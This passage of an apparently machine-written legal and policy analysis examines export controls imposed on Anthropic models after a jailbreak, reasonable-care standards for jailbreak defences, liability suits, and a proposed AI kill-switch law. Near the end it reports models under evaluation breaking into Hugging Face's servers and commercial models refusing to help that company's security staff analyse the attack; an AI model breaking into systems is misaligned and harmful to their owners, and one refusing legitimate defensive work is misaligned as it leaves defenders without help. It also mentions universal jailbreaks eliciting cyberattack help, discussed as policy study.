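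Both provisions apply only if letting someone use a model counts as an export. Export law treats the release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Giving that person a copy of the model's weights would probably qualify. But users of a hosted model receive only its answers, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of the model's ability by training its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the same rules exclude the machine-readable form of software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

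Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers another theory, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology under export rules. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. If the theory is right, the United States already restricts some precise instructions when the recipient is a foreigner. The theory supports controls on particular answers better than it supports a ban on all foreign use of a model. To defend such a ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

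Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might not survive a First Amendment challenge. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Four House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick what evidence he relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and whether the department had followed the required consultation process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

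Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered some of these questions at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said such letters do not require other departments' formal agreement.

### The terms of the return

On June 26 Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The company also promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and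 computing power for joint research.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that his letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. In its statement of June 12, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

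During the talks, press accounts said officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. The Decoder suggested that the government was asking for the impossible, and Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If officials did demand an unbreakable model, they later dropped the demand. Sacks had publicly asked only for a fix for the reported jailbreak, and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had a new classifier that Anthropic says nearly always stops that technique. The government therefore settled for something closer to reasonable care, but nobody had defined in advance what care it expected.

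### A yardstick for reasonable care

FAR.AI has proposed a definition that legislators or courts could use. Its Minimal Standard requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", strong enough that no known or easily found version of a listed set of jailbreaks can reliably get operational compliance. It covers CBRN weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues ask only that a company use defences already common in the industry against attacks that are easy to obtain. They leave open how secure a model ought to be, which they call a complex question.

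The standard would simplify a negligence case. Companies accused of carelessness often argue that a precaution was impractical, but that is hard to argue when competitors already use it. FAR.AI's results show that the standard can clearly separate the leading models. The standard does not require perfection, so one harmful answer would not prove a violation.

A model can pass the tests and still be vulnerable, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The word "reliably" also needs a numerical definition. Under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, an attack that worked on 50 of 72 requests would not count. Because the tests do not check accuracy, a company could also fail when its model gives useless instructions.

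The standard may also be harder to meet than it appears. Timm and colleagues write that developers can comply just by adopting published defences, but they attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A court might have to give a new company time to catch up. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, and it also tests models for developers before release. A legislature would therefore do better to have a public body adopt a dated version than to write FAR.AI's current rules into law.

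In the hypothetical incident, whether the company met the standard would depend on how the jailbreak worked. The company fell short if the jailbreak combined techniques from FAR.AI's list. If the technique was new, the company could have met the standard even though it left a confirmed jailbreak open for 27 days. A definition of reasonable care would therefore need a separate rule on how quickly providers must respond to reports.

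A company that fully complies with an industry standard might still be held liable in court. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm. Tug owners did not yet generally supply radios, but Judge Hand still held these owners liable, writing that there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A court could find that every provider should have screened answers about chemical weapons, even if few did. A company that lags behind its competitors is not automatically negligent, but it would have to explain why it lagged.

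### Lawsuits and investigations over violence

Courts may soon have to decide what care AI companies owe to victims of violence, though the best-known lawsuits do not depend on a jailbreak. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions that she was plotting against him. The lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting concern ChatGPT's answers to the gunman's practical questions.

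A company's safeguards might help a plaintiff injured after a jailbreak show that the harm was foreseeable, since the company built them to prevent exactly that kind of harm. But carelessness might be harder to show, because the company took precautions and the user deliberately defeated them. A report that the company ignored could then decide the case, as could a warning from the company's own monitoring, such as OpenAI's flag on the account of the suspected gunman in Tumbler Ridge.

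Besides his criminal investigation of OpenAI, Florida's attorney general has requested an emergency order to stop the company from developing models, according to Engadget. The order would go further than Lutnick's letter, which restricted access to two finished models.

A bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would instead limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI testified in favour of it in April 2026 but later retreated from that position, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic lobbied against it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Limiting liability could make companies more willing to document jailbreaks, but it would remove much of the financial pressure to fix them.

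### Proposals in Congress

When GAO published its test of four chatbots in November 2026, Senator Hassan said that Congress "must quickly take up and pass legislation to address AI safety threats". She is to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, and one of the committee's first hearings will examine the risks of AI, according to MeriTalk. In MeriTalk's account, she did not say which duty the legislation should impose. GAO's results would not be enough to decide this either, because without knowing GAO's methods, outsiders cannot tell which providers had been careless.

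The newsletter article *Thinking Outside the Box* describes a more specific bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, before the report. It would require developers of the most capable models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures for a system judged capable of catastrophic harm. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

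The bill would give the government explicit authority to do what it did to Fable 5 under export law, and an order to slow a model could be less disruptive than a complete shutdown. The bill would not settle how dangerous a jailbreak must be to justify an order, because its test is whether a system is capable of catastrophic harm. A very capable model with excellent safeguards might meet that test as easily as a poorly protected one.

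Testing before release is officially voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2 invites developers to give federal evaluators up to 30 days of access before a public release, and it rules out mandatory licensing. The criteria for which models qualify are classified, so a developer may not know in advance that its model qualifies. But the Fable 5 episode put pressure on companies to take part. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not, and OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Spencer Fane calls the framework "coercive in practice".

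Fable 5 was tested before its release, and Anthropic says the US government, the UK institute and others attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The US government still withdrew the model three days after launch. Pre-release tests can find weaknesses, but somebody must also decide beforehand which weaknesses are serious enough to stop a release.

### Models beyond the law's reach

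All of these duties are weaker for open-weight models, because the developer cannot repair or withdraw copies that other people already hold. Strict liability for altered copies might persuade American companies to stop publishing powerful models, but it would not affect the copies already in circulation. Testing before release is most useful here, because publication cannot be reversed. The testers would have to examine the model with its refusals removed, since an attacker could remove them.

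Foreign developers are even harder to regulate. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reproduced both the findings and the attack demonstration in Amazon's report, and the US government did not restrict it. Congress could ban American companies from hosting such a model, but people could still run it on their own computers. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks.

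Suppressing open-weight models would also hurt some defenders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commercial models refused, on safety grounds, to help its security staff analyse the records of the attack. *Thinking Outside the Box* reports that the staff instead used open-weight models on their own machines.

Strict duties on American providers may also push customers towards models that American law does not cover. When Fable 5 was withdrawn, the British member of parliament Tom Tugendhat said that hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. French politicians urged Europeans to support domestic companies such as Mistral. A withdrawal order can protect the public from one provider's model, but it also gives customers who fear another order a reason to move to a provider that the American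 government cannot shut down.
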